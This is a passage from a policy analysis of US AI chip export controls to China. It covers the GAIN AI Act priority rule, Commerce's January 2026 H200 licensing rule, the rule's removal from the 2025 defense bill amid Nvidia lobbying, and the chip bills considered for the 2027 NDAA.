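The rule covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. BIS used to presume denial of license applications for these chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the seller makes the required certifications. BIS still presumes denial for Blackwell chips. Chinese buyers must describe how they screen their own customers, and an American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export. The chips also incur a 25 percent tariff because they pass through the United States.

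| | GAIN AI Act | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American orders | No backlog for the same chip or a comparable one | No delay to American orders for any of the seller's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times |
| Factory capacity | No foreseeable loss of capacity for US buyers (amendment 3714) | No diversion of capacity from similar or better chips for US users |
| Limit on volume | None | Half the computing power of the same product shipped to US customers |
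| Right of first refusal | US buyers have 15 business days to claim the chips | None |
| If the seller cannot certify | BIS must refuse the license | BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Who can relax the terms | Congress | Commerce |

On paper, some of Commerce's terms are stricter than the ones the industry called unworkable. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks about delays to any of the seller's advanced chips, while the Act covered only comparable ones. The Bureau also mentions both new and existing orders. But the volume limit is looser than it sounds, because the count of American shipments starts when a product first went on sale. An older chip such as the H200 therefore begins with years of American shipments already counted.

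The largest difference is who can enforce the promise. Under Commerce's rule, an American buyer has no claim to the chips, and officials decide whether the seller's data are good enough. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Sacks would count that freedom as an advantage. ArcaMax reported that in January 2026 he endorsed a post on X complaining that a different bill, which would let Congress review chip licenses, "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the country against China. The same objection applies to the GAIN AI Act. A president who wants to trade chip sales for something else from Beijing needs to be able to change the terms, even though companies waiting for chips would prefer that he couldn't.

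Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Companies on that list, including Baidu and the carmaker BYD, accounted for about 31 percent of the approved chips. Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

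Far fewer chips arrived. Reuters found in May that none had been delivered, and in July Kessler told the committee that there had been "very few" deliveries. The first H200s to clear Chinese import controls went to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong and still needed Beijing's permission. Kress then announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

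The licenses weaken Neuffer's claim that no company could certify its supply. BIS accepts a commitment to certify before export, so an approval alone does not prove that a company certified. But Nvidia had to certify before it could ship under these terms, and it did ship. Certifying was easy at first because Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock, which needed no new factory capacity, and the officials it answered to wanted the sales to go ahead. Certifying under the Act would have been much riskier for a chipmaker, which would have faced automatic denial and thousands of American customers able to point to a late order.

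The Hong Kong stockpile is also the kind of case Banks and Warren had in mind. Their rule would have given American buyers the chance to claim those 600,000 chips before they left for China. But many buyers may not have wanted them, since by late 2026 sellers were struggling to find American buyers for older Nvidia servers.

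## How the Senate adopted the rule and Congress dropped it

Banks and Warren attached their rule to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. Other technology bills rarely pass. Members proposed many AI bills in 2025, and none had become law by December (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). A measure in the final NDAA becomes law along with military pay and weapons programs, and a president who dislikes it has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed an NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

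### Into the Senate's bill

Senators file hundreds of amendments to the NDAA and vote separately on only a few. Banks and Warren filed their rule as Amendment 3714 on September 2, 2025, and it never got its own vote. It advanced because Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman and the bill's floor manager, put a version of it in his own package of additions two days later.

Packages like this one let a chairman settle many requests at once. Wicker's also contained sanctions on Chinese state-controlled entities that finance opioid trafficking, sanctions on countries that wrongfully detain Americans, and the repeal of a 2019 Syria sanctions law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA*. The Foreign Relations Committee had already approved the opioid and detention measures, but the chip rule had no comparable committee approval.

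Sacks reportedly appealed to Senate Republicans that month to oppose the rule, but Wicker's package kept it.

The House passed its defense bill without the rule on September 10, by 231 to 196. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed a version of the rule to the House Rules Committee, but Mondaq reported that the proposal never reached the floor. The majority's leaders control that committee, and it decides which amendments members may vote on.

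The House bill also left out the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). House leaders may therefore have wanted to keep all chip controls out of the bill, whatever they thought of the priority rule's wording.

The Senate passed its version of the defense bill on October 9 by 77 to 20. That vote is a poor measure of support for the priority rule, because senators who disliked the rule could have voted yes for the sake of other parts of the bill. Wicker's willingness to include the rule is better evidence of Republican support, though a chairman may also include a measure to satisfy its sponsors.

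### The autumn negotiations

The House and Senate then had to agree on one text. In recent years, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees have usually negotiated it in private, without a formal conference. On subjects outside their committees' expertise, they normally consult the committees responsible, which for export controls are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Party leaders also have a say.

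This gave the rule's opponents an advantage. A provision that only one chamber has passed drops out unless the other accepts it, so opponents could block the priority rule without a majority against it if House negotiators refused it.

Its sponsors introduced their standalone bills during these talks. The bills had little chance of passing on their own before the end of the year. Their more practical use was probably to give the negotiators a replacement text that answered some of the industry's complaints.

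Bloomberg Government reported in November that the White House had asked Congress to reject the measure. Sacks stated his views publicly on X, but accounts of what officials asked for in private depend on press reports.

Nvidia's spokespeople had also been attacking the rule in public since September. It is harder to establish how much the company spent to defeat it, because companies must report each quarter what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not how much went to each bill. The totals also leave out political gifts. At a hearing a year later, Warren said that Huang had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million toward Trump's ballroom, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She suggested that the money had bought favorable treatment but offered no direct evidence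 that it affected the chip rule.

### December 3, 2025

Huang came to Washington on December 3. He told reporters that he had discussed export controls with Trump that day, and he then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He also told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he had come to "answer questions about AI", according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

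Huang publicly accepted the aim of the priority rule, saying that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". But he objected to limits on what else Nvidia could sell, and said China would not accept chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

Most of the Republicans at the meeting would not discuss it, but Brown reported that a handful called it productive. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said senators were still open to a wide range of policies. John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away because he did not consider Huang, Nvidia's chief, an objective source on sales to China. He said Huang had "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret and said he should testify in public.

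By then the negotiators had probably made their decision. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) appeared at 12:50 p.m. Washington time that day and reported that lawmakers had kept the rule out. Nvidia's earlier lobbying and the White House's opposition are likelier causes of that decision than the meetings.

Bloomberg's report relied on one unnamed person familiar with the bill, who warned that the situation could still change. The House Armed Services Committee confirmed the report on the night of Sunday, December 7, when it released a compromise text of more than 3,000 pages. MeriTalk reported that the text contained neither the GAIN AI Act nor a proposed ban on state AI laws that Trump wanted. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

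Neither chamber voted to remove the rule, so "rejects" in the Bloomberg headline is slightly too strong. Bloomberg attributes the decision to lawmakers without naming any. Formally, the decision was made by the negotiators and the House and Senate leaders who approved their text. It has not been publicly established which of them insisted on dropping the rule, or whether Trump or his staff spoke to that person.

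Warren later said Huang's lobbying had killed the chip provisions. Nvidia got the result it wanted, but the public evidence doesn't show how much was due to its influence and how much to the White House, which had its own reasons for wanting to sell chips to China. Large companies were also divided, with Microsoft and Amazon reportedly supporting the rule. The rule's main weakness was that the House bill didn't include it, so it depended on House negotiators whose party's president opposed it.

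### Did the rule belong in a defense bill?

Supporters of attaching the GAIN AI Act to the NDAA had a good precedent. The act would have amended the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind today's licensing rules, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

The 2018 law is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of it before it went into the defense bill. Amendment 3714 had been public for two days when Wicker took up the idea.

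The Senate passed its version in October, and in November the sponsors published bills that fixed drafting problems, such as the undefined term "backlog". A committee might have caught these problems earlier, since witnesses and committee members usually raise them before a bill reaches the floor.

Committee jurisdiction is a weaker objection. The Armed Services committees do not normally handle Commerce Department licenses, but Congress often overlooks committee boundaries when its leaders want something passed. The compromise text that left out the priority rule also restricted American investment in advanced Chinese technology. Warren welcomed that provision as an important step. Investment policy is no closer to the Armed Services committees' usual work than chip exports are, so jurisdiction alone cannot explain why negotiators dropped the priority rule but kept the investment restrictions.

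Supporters can also reply that a committee chairman can quietly stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. Adding a measure to the NDAA gets around that chairman. But a provision can be removed from the NDAA as quietly as it was added. Because the rule had no separate vote in October, its sponsors had no count of supporters to show the negotiators in December.

The argument returned the following year in Tiahrt (2026), *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked Congress to keep chip controls out of the next defense bill so as not to harm the AI chip industry. He was objecting to the controls themselves as much as to where Congress puts them. The House had already passed a defense bill that was not clean. On July 22, 2026, it attached the SAVE America Act, which concerns voter eligibility, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities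 included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

### The next defense bill

After losing in December 2025, supporters of chip controls first turned to the SAFE Act, a bill to write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. By the summer of 2026 they had settled on three others:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily ban sales of the strongest chips to China and other countries of concern, and would give Congress time to review licenses for weaker ones.
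- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Neither the Chip Security Act nor the MATCH Act is about who gets to buy chips first. The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with American supply, but differently from the GAIN AI Act. Under the version that Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced in April 2026, Commerce would have to certify to Congress, before approving a license, that the sale would not harm the US defense industrial base. The certification would cover the availability of chips to US persons and the availability of major components such as high-bandwidth memory (U.S. Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

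Officials, not the seller, would make this promise, and the bill's certification provisions give American buyers no right to claim the chips. A startup with a late order could complain to Commerce or its senator, but it could not claim priority over a Chinese customer. The bill does name memory, however, which directly addresses the complaint that H200s for China use parts that American orders need.

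Much else in the bill matches the November 2025 GAIN AI Act, including the performance thresholds and the category of trusted US persons.

The new element is a second, higher set of thresholds for "restricted" chips: a TPP of at least 21,000, or a performance density of at least 21 together with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19, so it falls below both. Blackwell's top chips are well above them. The sponsors seem to have drawn the line between the H200, which Trump had agreed to sell, and Blackwell, which he had not. The limits are much lower for chips first sold after January 1, 2026.

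The bill would still block H200 sales to China for a time. It would cancel every existing license to sell the H200 and similar chips there, and Commerce would have to refuse new applications until two weeks after it had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. In the short run, this is stricter than the priority rule, which would have let sales continue if American orders were filled on time.

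### From the manager's package to the final text

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 5, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-July, the three chip bills went into the manager's amendment, the same kind of package that had carried the GAIN AI Act. A news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office as *Tech* (2026) attributed this to multiple unnamed sources. Banks then announced it himself, as WBIW reported in *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

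The word "secures" was premature. On July 14, Senate Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defense bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran. Three months later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, so the full Senate had evidently not passed its own. The three bills had advanced less far through Congress than the GAIN AI Act had by the same point in 2025.

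The three measures were better placed politically. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all of them with bipartisan support, which partly answered the complaint that chip rules were being rushed through a defense bill. The tech industry opposed them, but as of mid-July the administration had taken no public position.

Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news in November of Huang's past relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had made Congress more likely to act (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang says he gave the agent no confidential information.

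Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 after the midterm elections and have promised hearings on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Plan AI Hearings as Nvidia Revives Chip Export Debate* (2026). Warren would likely chair the Banking Committee. Opponents of chip controls who hope to delay the current bills into the new Congress could therefore face tougher ones.

### Huang returns to the Banking Committee

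On December 3, 2026, exactly a year after his private meeting, Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, the public hearing Warren had asked for. He was back as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence, during which Trump had called him twice, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that export control bills by McCormick, Banks and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska should be part of the NDAA, and that he hoped Huang would support the legislation. It was the first time Scott had signaled support for the chip measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His statement was the most important one for the defense bill because his committee is responsible for export controls, so negotiators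 lose one of their easiest reasons to leave the measures out.

Huang's position on American priority had hardly changed in a year. He wrote in his testimony (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He also wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, which is the usual argument for selling more chips abroad. He added that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose.

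Huang conceded more on smuggling, telling Scott that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. That admission supports the case for the Chip Security Act more than the case for the priority rule. Banks was unconvinced by the testimony as a whole, telling CNN that it contained "inconsistencies" and that there was a "good chance" Huang had lied (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*).

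As of December 5, 2026, the three chip bills are under consideration for the final defense bill. Warren said at the hearing that she and her colleagues were still working to pass them this year. The White House has publicly supported Huang, and in January Sacks endorsed criticism of letting Congress review chip licenses, but neither amounts to a formal position on the bills now under negotiation. The GAIN AI Act's standalone versions will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
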